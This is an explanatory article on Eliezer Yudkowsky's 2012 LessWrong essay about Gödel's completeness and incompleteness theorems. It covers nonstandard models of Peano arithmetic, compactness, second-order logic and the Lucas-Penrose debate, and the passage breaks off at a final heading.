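# Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Godel's Completeness and Incompleteness Theorems" (2012)

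## What is the essay, and what logic does a reader need to follow it?

"Godel's Completeness and Incompleteness Theorems" is an essay on mathematical logic by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He posted it on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality, on 25 December 2012. It discusses two theorems by the logician Kurt Gödel that appear to contradict each other. Both concern first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there exists" range over individual objects only. The completeness theorem shows that whatever follows from a set of first-order axioms can be proved from those axioms. The incompleteness theorem shows that some truths about the counting numbers cannot be proved from the usual first-order axioms for them. Yudkowsky argues that the theorems are compatible, and that together they show that no first-order axioms can distinguish 0, 1,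 2 and so on from certain larger structures that resemble them.

The essay is a dialogue between a questioner, whose lines are in plain text, and a logician, whose lines are in quotation marks. The questioner often makes the mistakes an educated reader would make. Early on, he recites the popular account of incompleteness with some pride, and the logician tells him it is wrong.

The essay belongs to *Highly Advanced Epistemology 101 for Beginners*, a series of linked posts, which LessWrong calls a sequence. The contents page (Yudkowsky, 2018) lists it fourth of five posts under "Mathematics and Logic". It follows "Proofs, Implications, and Models", "Logical Pinpointing" and "Standard and Nonstandard Numbers", the last of which appeared only five days earlier. The next post, "Second-Order Logic", in which the same two speakers argue about a stronger logic, appeared on 4 January 2013. In the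 opening post, "The Useful Idea of Truth", Yudkowsky says that the sequence also sets up another one, "Open Problems in Friendly AI". Friendly AI is his name for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial by design. He had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Five weeks after the essay appeared, the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and announced a "singular focus on research" (MIRI, 2013).

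### Proof, and truth in every model

The essay depends on the difference between what someone can prove from the axioms and what is true wherever the axioms are true. "Proofs, Implications, and Models" teaches this difference with kittens. Suppose that all kittens are little and that everything little is innocent. Then all kittens are innocent. Yudkowsky draws four small universes of kittens and dogs, some big, some little, some innocent, some evil. In three of them, at least one premise is false. But nobody can draw a universe in which both premises are true and some kitten is not innocent, because that kitten would violate the first premise if it were big and the second if it were little.

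Logicians call such a universe a model of the axioms when every axiom is true in it. X ⊨ Y means that Y is true in every model of X, which is the semantic side of logic. X ⊢ Y means that a finite series of permitted steps leads from X to Y, which is the syntactic side. A reader can check each step by its form alone, without imagining any universe. This makes proofs useful, because nobody can inspect all the models one by one. There are infinitely many, and some contain more objects than any infinite list could hold.

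A permitted step must never lead from a truth to a falsehood. Yudkowsky shows what goes wrong otherwise with an old trick in algebra. Start from x = y = 1. Multiply by x to get x² = xy, subtract y² from both sides, and factor:

(x + y)(x − y) = y(x − y)

Cancelling (x − y) leaves x + y = y, or 2 = 1. With the numbers substituted, the lines read 1 = 1, 1 = 1, 0 = 0, 0 = 0, and then 2 = 1, so the error is in the cancelling, which divided by zero. Classical logic has no rule that leads from a true statement to a false one. Its rules are sound, which means that if X ⊢ Y then X ⊨ Y. The completeness theorem addresses whether the converse also holds.

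### Three axioms and their unwanted models

In *Logical Pinpointing* the logician claims never to have heard of numbers, and the questioner has to explain them. There is a number 0, the questioner begins, and every number x has a successor Sx, so that 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. Very well, the logician replies, and pictures two objects that succeed each other, with SS0 = 0. The questioner forbids that: 0 is not the successor of anything. The logician bends the loop back to 1 instead, with SSS0 = S0. So the questioner adds that numbers with the same successor are the same number. This settles it, because 2 and 0 would both have 1 as their successor, hence would be one number, and then the successor of 1 would be 0 after all. A last repair stops other chains from starting somewhere else. The rules now come to this:

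- Every number has a successor.
- If Sx = Sy, then x = y.
- 0 is a number, and the only one that is not a successor.

"Standard and Nonstandard Numbers" opens with a structure that fits this description but is not the counting numbers, although most people would think the description a fair one. The structure contains the standard numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, each of which can be reached from 0 in finitely many steps. It also contains three objects in a ring, with A followed by B, B by C, and C by A, and a separate chain …, −2′, −1′, 0′, 1′, 2′, … that has no end in either direction. It fits the description because every object has a successor, no two objects share one, and only 0 lacks a predecessor.

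To remove the ring, the questioner first suggests an axiom that nothing is equal to A. The logician objects that nobody has said what A is, and that a logic without rings should have no way to refer to a member of one. The questioner then proposes to forbid any group of numbers in which each member is the successor of another member. This would remove both the ring and the endless chain, since each of their members succeeds another. But the logician replies that this is a claim about groups, which goes beyond first-order logic. "Every kitten adores some other kitten" is a first-order sentence. Second-order logic also applies "for all" and "there exists" to properties or collections of objects, and it is needed for "There is no collection of kittens in which every kitten is adored by another member."

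### Induction, one formula at a time

First-order logic can in fact remove the ring, with the help of induction. A formula with a blank x in it sorts the numbers into those of which it is true and those of which it is false. For instance, x + 2 = x · 2 is true of 2 alone, and "there is a y such that x = 2y + 1" is true of exactly the odd numbers. For every such formula Φ, Peano arithmetic (PA) has the axiom

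(Φ(0) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → Φ(Sx))) → ∀n Φ(n)

This means that if Φ is true of 0, and is true of a number's successor whenever it is true of the number, then Φ is true of every number. Logicians call this a schema because it gives a separate axiom for each of the infinitely many formulas Φ. PA consists of the schema, the successor axioms above, and the usual rules for addition and multiplication (x + 0 = x, x + Sy = S(x + y), x · 0 = 0, x · Sy = x · y + x).

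Now let Φ(x) be the formula x ≠ SSSx, which means "x is not three steps after itself". Φ is true of 0, because 0 is not a successor and so cannot equal SSS0. Suppose Φ is true of some x but false of Sx. Then Sx = SSSSx, so x and SSSx have the same successor. Numbers with the same successor are equal, so x = SSSx, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore, whenever Φ is true of x, it is true of Sx, and by the induction axiom for Φ, no number is three steps after itself. But A is three steps after itself, so a structure containing the ring is not a model of PA. The same argument with a different number of S's rules out rings of every other size, each by its own instance of the schema. One could instead adopt "no number equals itself plus three" as an axiom, but as the questioner remarks, it looks like something one ought to prove.

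The endless chain can't be dealt with in the same way. That would take a formula true of 0, 1, 2 and so on and false of everything in the chain, such as "x is a finite number of steps from 0", but no first-order formula can do this in a model of PA that has extra numbers. If Φ were true of exactly the standard numbers, it would be true of 0 and of the successor of every number it was true of, so the induction schema would make it true of the extra numbers too. Yudkowsky explains that a first-order formula describes how the structure looks from one point in it, whereas being a single connected chain is a feature of the whole.

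This explains why first-order induction does not rule out the extra numbers, but it does not yet prove that a model of PA with extra numbers exists. Logicians call such a model nonstandard, and the Gödel essay sets out to prove that one exists.

### How the extra numbers are arranged

The drawing with a single endless chain is only a sketch. Several early readers took it for an actual model of PA, and Yudkowsky reworded the post. One extra chain would be possible if successor were the only operation, but addition rules it out.

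It follows from PA that any number w in the chain is greater than 0, 1 and every other standard number. Then w + w is greater than w + 1, w + 2 and every other number reachable from w in finitely many steps, so it must lie in a later chain. Every number is even or odd, so some v satisfies v + v = w or v + v + 1 = w. This v cannot be standard, because w would then be standard too, and it is below w by more than any standard number, so it lies in an earlier chain. Halving the sum of two numbers from different chains gives a number in another chain between them. So there is no first or last chain, and there are more chains between any two.

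The rational numbers have this kind of order, and Georg Cantor proved that every countable order of the kind (countable meaning that its members can be numbered 0, 1, 2, …) is a copy of theirs. A countable nonstandard model therefore begins with the standard numbers and continues with one copy of the integers, negative and positive, for each rational number. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Nonstandard Models of True Arithmetic* give the same picture for a much stronger theory than PA, the collection of all first-order sentences true of the standard numbers. Nobody could write that collection down, but it still has nonstandard models, so a missing axiom is not the cause of the trouble.

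We can describe little more than the order, because in 1959 Stanley Tennenbaum proved that no countable nonstandard model of PA has an addition or a multiplication that a computer could carry out.

The questioner wonders whether the extra numbers matter, since every formula that induction establishes is true of them too. Yudkowsky shows that they do with the example of a computer program that never stops. The program has not halted at step 0, step 1, or any other standard step, but a nonstandard model may contain a nonstandard step at which the program, as described in arithmetic, has halted. If there is such a model, "this program runs forever" is not true in every model of PA, so PA cannot prove it. PA can always prove that a program halts if it does. For example, if a program halts at step 97, PA proves this because every model contains 97.

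### One axiom for all collections

Second-order logic replaces the whole schema with a single axiom:

∀P: (P(0) ∧ ∀x(P(x) → P(Sx))) → ∀n P(n)

The second-order induction axiom looks almost the same as the first-order schema, but its P stands for any collection of numbers, whether or not a formula picks it out. There are uncountably many collections and only countably many formulas, so the schema doesn't cover most collections.

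One collection that escapes it is P, which contains the standard numbers and nothing else. P contains 0, and whenever P contains a number, it also contains the next one. The members of an extra chain are no exception, because they are not in P and the condition applies only to numbers that are. By the axiom, P therefore contains every number. So there is no extra chain, ring, or anything else besides the standard numbers.

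The questioner objects that this explanation uses the phrase "standard numbers", which is what needed explaining, so the logician restates the axiom without it. Imagine someone who answers yes or no to each number, says yes to 0, and says yes to the successor of every number that got a yes. Accepting second-order induction means believing that this person can never say no to any number, even if the answers come at random or from a superintelligence. If he said no to 42, we could ask about 41, then 40, and catch him breaking his rule by the time we reached 0. If he said no to 0′, we could keep asking about smaller numbers forever without catching him, and the axiom excludes this situation. Someone who accepts only the first-order schema believes something weaker, that no formula can be true of 0 and of the successor of every number it is true of, yet false of some number.

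With extra objects gone, any two structures that satisfy the axioms match exactly, because their zeros can be paired, then the successors of their zeros, and so on, with nothing left over on either side. Richard Dedekind proved this in 1888. Logicians say that the axioms have one model up to isomorphism, meaning that all their models have the same structure, even if the objects differ. The result depends on P ranging over every collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* explains that it no longer holds for general models, in which P may range over fewer collections, and the main objections to second-order logic start there.

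### Why one structure matters to Yudkowsky

Mathematicians can prove a great deal from PA without caring how many models it has. Yudkowsky cares because he wants to know what "2 + 2 = 4" is about, a question he raises in *Logical Pinpointing*. A belief about the sky is about something that causes light to reach the eye, but numbers have no location and cause nothing. His answer is that the axioms supply the subject matter. They "pin down that we're talking about numbers as opposed to something else", rather than making guesses about objects that people already had in view. This is why the logician, after supplying the second-order induction axiom, interrupts the questioner, who has begun to lay down rules for addition, and says they are done. Only one structure satisfies the axioms at that point, so every meaningful statement about it is already true or false, and second-order logic can define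 addition from successor anyway. Four apples in a bowl conform to the pattern because of physics, without needing axioms, while two clouds that merge into one don't conform to it.

If axioms are meant to pin down what we are talking about, then axioms with many models fail to do so. Someone who could specify the numbers only through PA would not have settled whether "number" covers just 0, 1, 2 and so on, or also endless further chains after them. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes raise the same worry in a similar way. People who use the name "Fido" have scratched the dog it refers to behind the ears. They have no such contact with numbers, and everyday counting covers only the very beginning of the series, so number words get their meaning mostly from mathematical theory, which has nonstandard models.

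Dedekind's proof does not oblige anyone to accept this account of meaning. People counted for thousands of years before there were axioms, and presumably they meant the ordinary numbers. The questioner raises a similar objection in *Second-Order Logic*, and the logician replies by imagining a species that cannot form the idea of "all properties". Its members might feel sure that one model of PA was special, but they could not say which. On this reply, early counters could mean the ordinary numbers because they already had the idea of "all properties", even if nobody had written it down.

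The argument requires that first-order logic cannot rule out nonstandard numbers, not merely that nobody has yet found the right axioms. At the end of "Standard and Nonstandard Numbers", the questioner complains that people often call things impossible after thinking about them for five seconds. He had himself supposed that ruling out the ring required second-order logic, until he saw a first-order formula do it. The logician insists that this impossibility is definite and that even a superintelligence could not get around it. The Gödel essay opens with the questioner's retort: "How could you, in your finiteness, possibly know that?"

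## How can the completeness and incompleteness theorems both be true?

The logician answers with Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The questioner's popular account of the theorem describes Gödel's method correctly, but he draws the wrong conclusion from it.

### Coding proofs as numbers

Arithmetic is about numbers and a proof is a list of formulas, so Gödel needed a way to turn lists into numbers and back. The questioner's example is the list 3, 7, 1, 4. Take the first four primes, raise each to the power of the matching entry, and multiply:

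2³ · 3⁷ · 5¹ · 7⁴ = 210,039,480

We can recover the list by dividing by 2 as often as possible (three times), then by 3 (seven times), 5 (once) and 7 (four times). No other list gives this number, because a number breaks down into primes in only one way. Formulas can be coded similarly. If #Φ is the code of Φ, then 2² · 3^#Φ can serve as the code of "not Φ", and 2³ · 3^#Φ · 5^#Ψ as the code of "Φ and Ψ". The exponent of 2 shows which connective it is. A proof is a list of formulas, so it also gets a number, usually an enormous one.

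Since anyone can check a proof by its form alone, Gödel could write an arithmetical formula, Prf(p, c), that is true of two numbers p and c exactly when p codes a proof of the formula whose code is c. For any two particular numbers, PA proves Prf(p, c) if p codes such a proof, and proves its negation if p does not.

The last step is to construct a sentence about its own code. A formula with a blank in it has a self-application, which is the result of writing the formula's own code number in the blank. Let B(x) be the formula "no number codes a proof of the self-application of the formula with code x", and let b be B's code. Writing b in B's blank gives a sentence G, which is B's self-application. Since b is B's code, the self-application that G is about is G itself. So G is true exactly if no number codes a proof of G, and PA can prove this equivalence. People often say that G asserts its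 own unprovability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* advises against taking this too literally, since the argument needs only the equivalence.

### Two senses of "complete"

The questioner concludes that G is true but has no proof within the system, and that this is Gödel's theorem. "Er... no," says the logician, and asks about the completeness theorem, which the questioner has never heard of. Here are the two theorems:

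- **Completeness theorem:** if a first-order sentence is true in every model of a set of first-order axioms, then there is a proof of it from those axioms.
- **First incompleteness theorem:** if a formal system is consistent and contains a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, then there is a sentence in its language that it neither proves nor disproves.

A formal system is one whose axioms and rules a machine could recognise. PA qualifies despite its infinitely many axioms, because a machine can easily check whether a formula is an instance of the induction schema.

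"Complete" has a different meaning in each theorem. In the completeness theorem it describes the rules of proof, which can prove from a set of axioms every sentence that holds in all models of those axioms. The incompleteness theorem is about the axioms themselves, and it means that they leave some sentence undecided. Yudkowsky gives the example of two axioms, that all kittens are little and that some little things are innocent. He draws one universe in which some kittens are innocent and another in which none are, and both axioms hold in each. So even with complete rules of proof, these axioms can't prove that some kittens are innocent or that none are.

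The theorems do not conflict. If PA neither proves nor disproves a sentence, the completeness theorem implies that the sentence is true in some models of PA and false in others.

One more axiom would settle the question about the kittens. PA is harder to fix, because adding G as an axiom produces a system with a new Gödel sentence. But the questioner is wrong that "every consistent mathematical system" has this trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists exceptions, including the theory of the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication, and Alfred Tarski's theory of the real numbers with both operations.

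The completeness theorem is equivalent to the statement that every consistent set of first-order axioms has a model. To see how this statement implies the usual form, suppose some sentence can't be proved from the axioms. Then we can add its negation to the axioms without causing a contradiction, since a contradiction would amount to a proof of the sentence. The enlarged set is therefore consistent, so it has a model, in which the axioms are true and the sentence is false. So a sentence that can't be proved from the axioms isn't true in all of their models.

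The logician begins to prove this form, but the questioner interrupts him. He proposes going through all the sentences of the language and adding each one or its negation to the axioms, since at least one of the two will always leave the axioms consistent. The usual proof also names an example of everything the axioms require to exist, and then builds the model out of the names.

### A model in which G is false

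We can now find the nonstandard model that the logician promised.

1. Suppose PA proved G. Some number would code the proof, and PA, which can settle such questions, would prove that it did. But PA also proves that G is true only if no number codes a proof of G, so it would prove not-G as well. Hence, if PA is consistent, it does not prove G.
2. Then PA plus not-G is consistent too, because a contradiction from not-G would be a proof of G.
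3. By the completeness theorem, PA plus not-G has a model.
4. G is true of the standard numbers, since by step 1 none of them codes a proof of it. So the model in step 3 is not the standard numbers.
5. G is false in this model, so the model must contain something that satisfies the formula "x codes a proof of G". It is not 0, 1, 2 or any other standard number, because PA proves of each of these that it codes no such proof, and whatever PA proves is true in the model. It is a nonstandard number.

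The logician calls such a number a nonstandard proof of G. He admits that it is hard to picture, but suggests something like "G, because not-not-G, because not-not-not-not-G", and so on backwards forever, with every step valid. This is a little misleading, because Prf also requires a proof to have a first line. A nonstandard proof with a nonstandard number of lines does have a first line, but someone stepping back from the last line one at a time would never reach it. No first-order axiom can rule this out by requiring proofs to be finite, for the same reason that none can require numbers to be finite.

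The essay's logician argues by contradiction. Suppose first-order axioms could rule out numbers with infinitely many predecessors. Then only the standard numbers would be left. G is true of them, so it would be true in every model, and by the completeness theorem it would have a proof. But by the incompleteness theorem G has no proof, so first-order axioms cannot rule out numbers with infinitely many predecessors.

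One commenter called this argument "tortured and unfortunate" and offered a shorter one. PA proves neither G nor not-G, so PA plus G and PA plus not-G are both consistent. Both therefore have models, and at most one of those models can be the standard numbers. The shorter argument is clearly better as exposition, since it shows where the extra model comes from. But it relies on PA not proving not-G, which requires slightly more than consistency. We must also assume that PA never proves that a number with some checkable property exists when there is none. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser avoided this assumption with a different sentence, roughly "for every proof of this sentence, there is a proof of its negation with a smaller code". The five steps above don't need the assumption either, because they use the fact that G is true of the standard numbers.

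Both versions work for any consistent first-order axioms that extend PA, as long as a machine could recognise them, so the logician does not need to examine the candidates one by one. But his conclusion that first-order logic cannot pin down the numbers at all also covers the collection of all first-order truths about the standard numbers. That collection is a complete theory whose members no machine could recognise, so the incompleteness theorem does not apply to it. For this case the essay needs its second argument, from the compactness theorem.

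### What the questioner got wrong

The questioner's mistake is in the phrase "true within that system", by which he seems to mean that G follows from the axioms. The completeness theorem rules this out, because whatever follows from the axioms has a proof, and G has none. When the logician presses him, he says that G "is implied by the axioms of first-order arithmetic", but G is false in one model of those axioms, so they don't imply it. The logician compares his reasoning to "All apples are plants. All fruits are plants. Therefore all apples are fruits", which is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true.

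But he had also said, more carefully, that if arithmetic is consistent and sound, then G has no proof and is therefore true. This is correct if "true" means true of the standard numbers, which is what nearly everyone means by a truth of arithmetic. Step 4 establishes that G is true in this sense. Logicians regularly call G "true but unprovable" with this meaning, so a reader who concluded from "Er... no" that the phrase itself is wrong would be mistaken. The phrase does need the qualification that G is unprovable *in PA*. One can prove G in a stronger system, such as PA with G added as an axiom.

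### Can people see what a machine cannot?

The essay then criticizes people who think the incompleteness theorem shows that human minds are superior to machines, because we can see that G is true and a formal system cannot prove it. The logician accuses them of "a horrendous logical fallacy". G doesn't follow from the first-order axioms, so they are claiming to see an implication that doesn't exist, and no well-designed AI would make this mistake.

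The philosopher J. R. Lucas makes the best-known argument of this kind in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961). A machine, he reasons, has a definite number of initial assumptions and types of operation. We can write these down as axioms and rules of inference, so anything the machine does corresponds to a proof in a formal system. That system has a Gödel sentence. The machine cannot produce it as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.

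Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a definite machine. If the mechanist loses, he can add the missing sentence, but this makes a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. Building in a procedure that adds such sentences forever doesn't help either, because the procedure is itself a definite rule, and the system it generates also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas needs only one difference between minds and machines, so he does not claim that minds are better in general.

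The physicist Roger Penrose gave a more intricate version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out in steps. Suppose that a formal system F captures all of a mathematician's reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so on this supposition F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the statement that F captures her reasoning. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, although F′ cannot prove it. But F′ should be able to prove whatever she can work out from the supposition. This is a contradiction, so no F captures all of her reasoning.

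The essay's charge doesn't apply to Lucas or Penrose. It applies to anyone who writes down the first-order axioms, claims that G follows from them, and faults the machine for not drawing the inference, and there are surely such people. Lucas considers a machine that adopts not-G as an axiom by mistake, and he says that its system would be "although not inconsistent, ... an unsound system", something like a strange geometry. So he knew that the axioms do not exclude not-G. He claims that G is true of the natural numbers, which it is. Penrose relies on the soundness of the mathematician's reasoning, which is also different from claiming that G follows from PA.

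The logician partly admits this when he mentions "a less stupid version" of the argument that uses second-order logic, where the axioms have only one model and G does follow from them. Yudkowsky could still fairly ask how Lucas can mean the standard numbers in particular without second-order logic, but Lucas wouldn't be committing a fallacy by failing to answer.

The more usual reply, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960, doesn't depend on nonstandard models. Step 1 showed only that *if* PA is consistent, G has no proof and is therefore true. This reasoning can be carried out inside PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". A machine that reasons in PA therefore gets as far as the person does. The person gets further only by accepting that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Most mathematicians would accept this without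 hesitation, but Lucas has to be able to do the same for any machine the mechanist names, however complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "highly implausible" and reports a wide consensus that arguments like his fail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Incompleteness ex machina* (2018), likewise argues that human mathematicians are no more certain than machines would be that a formal system is consistent when nobody has proved it.

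Lucas anticipated the objection. He grants that people contradict themselves, but says these are "mistakes rather than set policies", which we withdraw when we notice them. People also won't assert just anything, although an inconsistent system can prove any statement. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency to think at all. This may well be so, but the assumption could still be wrong. Lucas himself recalls that naive set theory seemed like common sense and turned out to be contradictory.

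Penrose's argument has the same difficulty with soundness. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks its weakest step is the claim that we know our reasoning is sound, and he tries to show that this claim leads to a contradiction. The computer scientist Drew McDermott points to Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted from 1879 until Percy Heawood found the error in 1890. Penrose answers that only "unassailable" results count and that ordinary slips can be corrected. McDermott finds this too vague, which seems right, since Kempe's proof presumably looked unassailable for eleven years.

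Paul Benacerraf also raised the possibility, in 1967, that each of us is a machine but cannot find out which one. In that case nobody could write down the Gödel sentence that was supposed to defeat the mechanist. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded, more cautiously than Lucas, that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. He believed the first, but only because he thought that reason would not pose questions it could never answer, and this does not follow from his theorem.

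One of Yudkowsky's readers objected to the charge at the time. The reader wrote that Douglas Hofstadter's book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* explains the theorem in the second-order way but then gives the superiority argument little weight, for reasons unrelated to the difference between the two logics. The reader agreed that the argument was wrong, but thought Yudkowsky should attack its strongest form or leave it alone. Hofstadter is a critic of Lucas. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hofstadter took up C. H. Whiteley's reply to Lucas, which uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas cannot assert it without contradicting himself, though everybody else can see that it is true, so Lucas appears to have the same weakness he finds in machines.

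Yudkowsky answered that these people claim a special ability to see implications that machines miss. He wrote that if some of them fail at basic logic while making this claim, their failure illustrates that humans are no better at such reasoning than machines would be. Another reader asked why someone couldn't have the special ability and also make mistakes. A third replied that the only evidence for the ability is the reasoning that contains the mistakes. This is a reasonable point against those who commit the fallacy, but only the objection about consistency answers Lucas.

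The recent success of AI in mathematics does not settle the matter either. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers, that he found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof depends only on the three standard axioms of the proof-checking program Lean. Lucas had already granted in 1961 that machines might produce truths of arithmetic far better than people can. The proof is a derivation in one formal system, and if that system is consistent, it still has a Gödel sentence. Lucas and his critics disagree about whether a person could always recognise such a sentence as true, and a theorem proved inside the system is no evidence either way.

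## What else can first-order logic not express, and does second-order logic help?

The essay's second argument covers the collection of all first-order truths about the standard numbers, which the argument from the Gödel sentence did not. The logician gives it when the questioner finds the Gödel argument "rather circuitous" and asks for a more direct way to see that a nonstandard model must exist.

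### A number greater than 0, 1, 2 and so on

The logician uses the compactness theorem: if every finite part of a collection of first-order sentences has a model, then the whole collection has a model. When asked whether he can explain why this is true, he says no, but it follows quickly from the completeness theorem. If a collection has no model, then by completeness a contradiction can be derived from it. A derivation has finitely many lines, so it uses only finitely many of the sentences. A contradiction follows from those sentences alone, so they have no model either.

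Suppose we add to PA a new name, c, for a single object, with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on, one for each standard number. The standard numbers are not a model of this theory, since none of them is greater than all the others. But any finite part of the theory contains only finitely many of the new axioms. If the largest of these is c > 2²⁵⁶, the standard numbers satisfy that part with c as 2²⁵⁶ + 1. So every finite part has a model, and by compactness the whole theory has one. In that model, c stands for something beyond all the standard numbers. The questioner asks whether c would then be larger than every number, and the answer is no, because c + 1 is larger.

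The argument still works if we replace PA with any set of first-order axioms that are true of the standard numbers, even the set of all first-order truths about them. In that case, the resulting model satisfies the same first-order sentences of arithmetic as the standard numbers, including G, but it still contains extra numbers. No other true first-order axiom could remove them, because the set already contains every one.

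### Limits on proof and limits on expression

The commenter who called the Gödel argument "tortured" also complained that the essay conflates two limits. PA has a model in which G is false because PA does not prove G, which is a limit on what we can prove. The model with c exists because of a limit on what first-order sentences can express, however many of them we can prove. To separate the two, the commenter imagined first-order logic without its rules of inference. Nobody could prove anything beyond the axioms, so the completeness theorem would fail. The compactness theorem would still hold, because it is only about which collections of sentences have models, and it can be proved without the completeness theorem.

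Yudkowsky originally wrote that a collection without a model yields a finite proof of a contradiction. He rewrote the passage to mention only models, but he didn't accept the larger complaint. He replied that nonstandard models are "just there" and don't come into existence when somebody proves a theorem. The commenter answered that if PA had settled every sentence of arithmetic, almost no mathematicians would have minded that some of its models contain extra numbers. Yudkowsky said that he was not writing for logicians concerned with Hilbert's program, the project of putting all of mathematics on a secure formal basis. He wanted to improve his readers' "gibberish-detection skills" and their thinking about what moral claims mean, and to stop them from trying to derive empirical facts from first principles.

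This is a fair defence of his emphasis, because if axioms are supposed to settle what "number" refers to, they fail if they allow an extra number, wherever it comes from. But then he needed only the compactness proof and could have left out the incompleteness theorem, which takes up about the first third of the essay. A reader who remembers only the argument from incompleteness could easily believe that a complete set of axioms would have solved the problem.

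### Finiteness and the sizes of infinity

First-order logic can express any particular finite size. For example, "there are exactly three objects" becomes "there are x, y and z, all different, and everything is one of them". But it can't express "finite" in general, because any first-order axioms with arbitrarily large finite models also have an infinite model. To prove this, we add the sentences "there are at least two objects", "there are at least three objects" and so on to the axioms. Any finite subset of the resulting sentences is true in a large enough finite model, so by compactness the whole set has a model, which must be infinite.

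In second-order logic, a single sentence can express that a universe is infinite. According to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, a universe is infinite if there is a transitive relation on it that everything bears to something and nothing bears to itself. "Less than" is such a relation on the numbers. A finite universe has none, because following the relation from object to object would eventually lead back to an earlier object, which by transitivity would bear the relation to itself. The negation of the second-order sentence therefore means "finite". If we combine it with "at least two", "at least three" and so on, every finite set of these sentences has a model, but all of them together have none. So the compactness theorem fails for second-order logic, and we can't use it to produce c.

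The essay also cites the Löwenheim-Skolem theorem, which is "roughly" that a first-order theory with an infinite model has models of every infinite size. To get a larger model, we add as many new names as needed, with axioms that they all name different things, and apply compactness. To get a countable model from a larger one, we start with a few of its objects. Whenever a formula is true of something in the large model, given the objects chosen so far, we add one such thing, and we keep going. There are only countably many formulas, so the collection stays countable, and the same sentences are true in it as in the large model.

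A reader pointed out that this last step depends on the size of the language. A theory with a name for each real number, and axioms that no two names refer to the same thing, has no countable model. The correct claim is that models exist in every infinite size at least as large as the language. The essay's examples still hold because PA and the usual axioms for sets use only a few symbols. There are uncountable models of PA and, if the axioms are consistent, countable models of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory (ZF), the standard first-order theory of sets.

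### Missing subsets

A countable model of ZF seems impossible, because Cantor proved that there are more sets of integers than integers. Given any list that assigns a set of integers to each integer, he took the set that contains n exactly when n is not in the nth set, which therefore differs from every set on the list.

The questioner recalls once thinking he had a counterexample. He wrote each number in binary and read off the positions of the 1s, so that 1 stood for {1}, 2 for {2}, 3 for {1, 2}, 4 for {3} and so on. After "an embarrassingly long interval" he tried Cantor's construction on it. The numbers 1 and 2 belong to their own sets and no later number does, so the construction gives {3, 4, 5, …}, which is missing from his list because he had listed all the finite sets but no infinite ones.

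A countable model of ZF can exist despite Cantor's argument because it doesn't contain every set of integers. The powerset axiom provides a set of only those subsets of A that exist in the model, and no first-order axiom can guarantee a set for every possible collection of A's members. The essay's example is a set that begins 3, 8, 17, 22, 28 and continues at random, so that no formula describes it. Such a set may exist in one model and be missing from another. From outside a countable model, we can number all the sets of integers in it. That numbering is itself a set, but the model doesn't contain it, so Cantor's theorem is still true inside the model.

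The logician introduces uncountability badly when he agrees that Cantor must have used second-order logic. As a reader objected, Cantor's proof is valid in first-order set theory. There, a set is "uncountable" if the model contains no numbering of its members, so whether a set is uncountable can depend on the model. The logician later gives much the same explanation.

Because of missing subsets, set theory also can't rule out extra numbers by defining the numbers as the smallest set that contains 0 and the successor of each of its members. If a model's set of numbers includes extra ones, the model must lack the subset containing only the standard numbers, because that subset would be a smaller set that meets the same conditions.

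### A machine that looks for contradictions

At the end of the essay, the questioner asks why anyone bothers with first-order logic, comparing it to eating with a fork when you have a spoon. The logician replies that "some people believe there is no spoon". In the sequel, the questioner defends second-order logic and the logician explains why some mathematicians distrust it.

The questioner's main reason is that second-order induction leaves only the standard numbers. He also thinks this affects what we should expect to see. A machine could work through every proof in PA and halt if it finds a contradiction. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so it has models in which the machine halts at a nonstandard step. Yet the questioner expects never to see the machine halt at any physical time, and seeing it halt would prove him wrong.

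The logician points out that ZF gives the same prediction, because ZF proves that PA has a model and so contains no contradiction. But we would need a stronger theory to show that a machine looking for contradictions in ZF never halts, and a still stronger one for a machine that searches that theory. The questioner says that anyone who keeps moving to stronger theories is secretly assuming that time has only standard steps. He also doubts that time obeys PA's infinitely many induction axioms separately, when one second-order axiom would explain them all.

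One reader raised the strong objection that a real machine runs for only a limited number of steps, and all the theories give the same results for those steps. If the machine has not halted by step one million, or by any other standard step, PA can prove this by following its operation up to that step. PA can therefore account for every observation anyone will make of the machine. It lacks only the general statement that the machine never halts, which would let us predict the observations without doing the calculations first.

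Another reader wanted both speakers to take ultrafinitism more seriously. Ultrafinitists doubt that some finite numbers, such as 2¹⁰⁰, exist. The obvious objection is to ask where the numbers stop existing in the series 2¹, 2², 2³ and so on. In a story the reader quoted, someone asks the ultrafinitist Alexander Esenin-Volpin whether each number exists, and he says yes every time but takes longer to answer, as though he were counting up to it. An ultrafinitist would not grant that "0, 1, 2 and so on" describes a definite infinite structure, so they would not ask which logic singles it out. The speakers don't discuss this view, though the logician suggests that the universe may run out of usable energy after a bounded time. The questioner answers that he wouldn't want to build an AI that assumed so.

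### What "all properties" takes for granted

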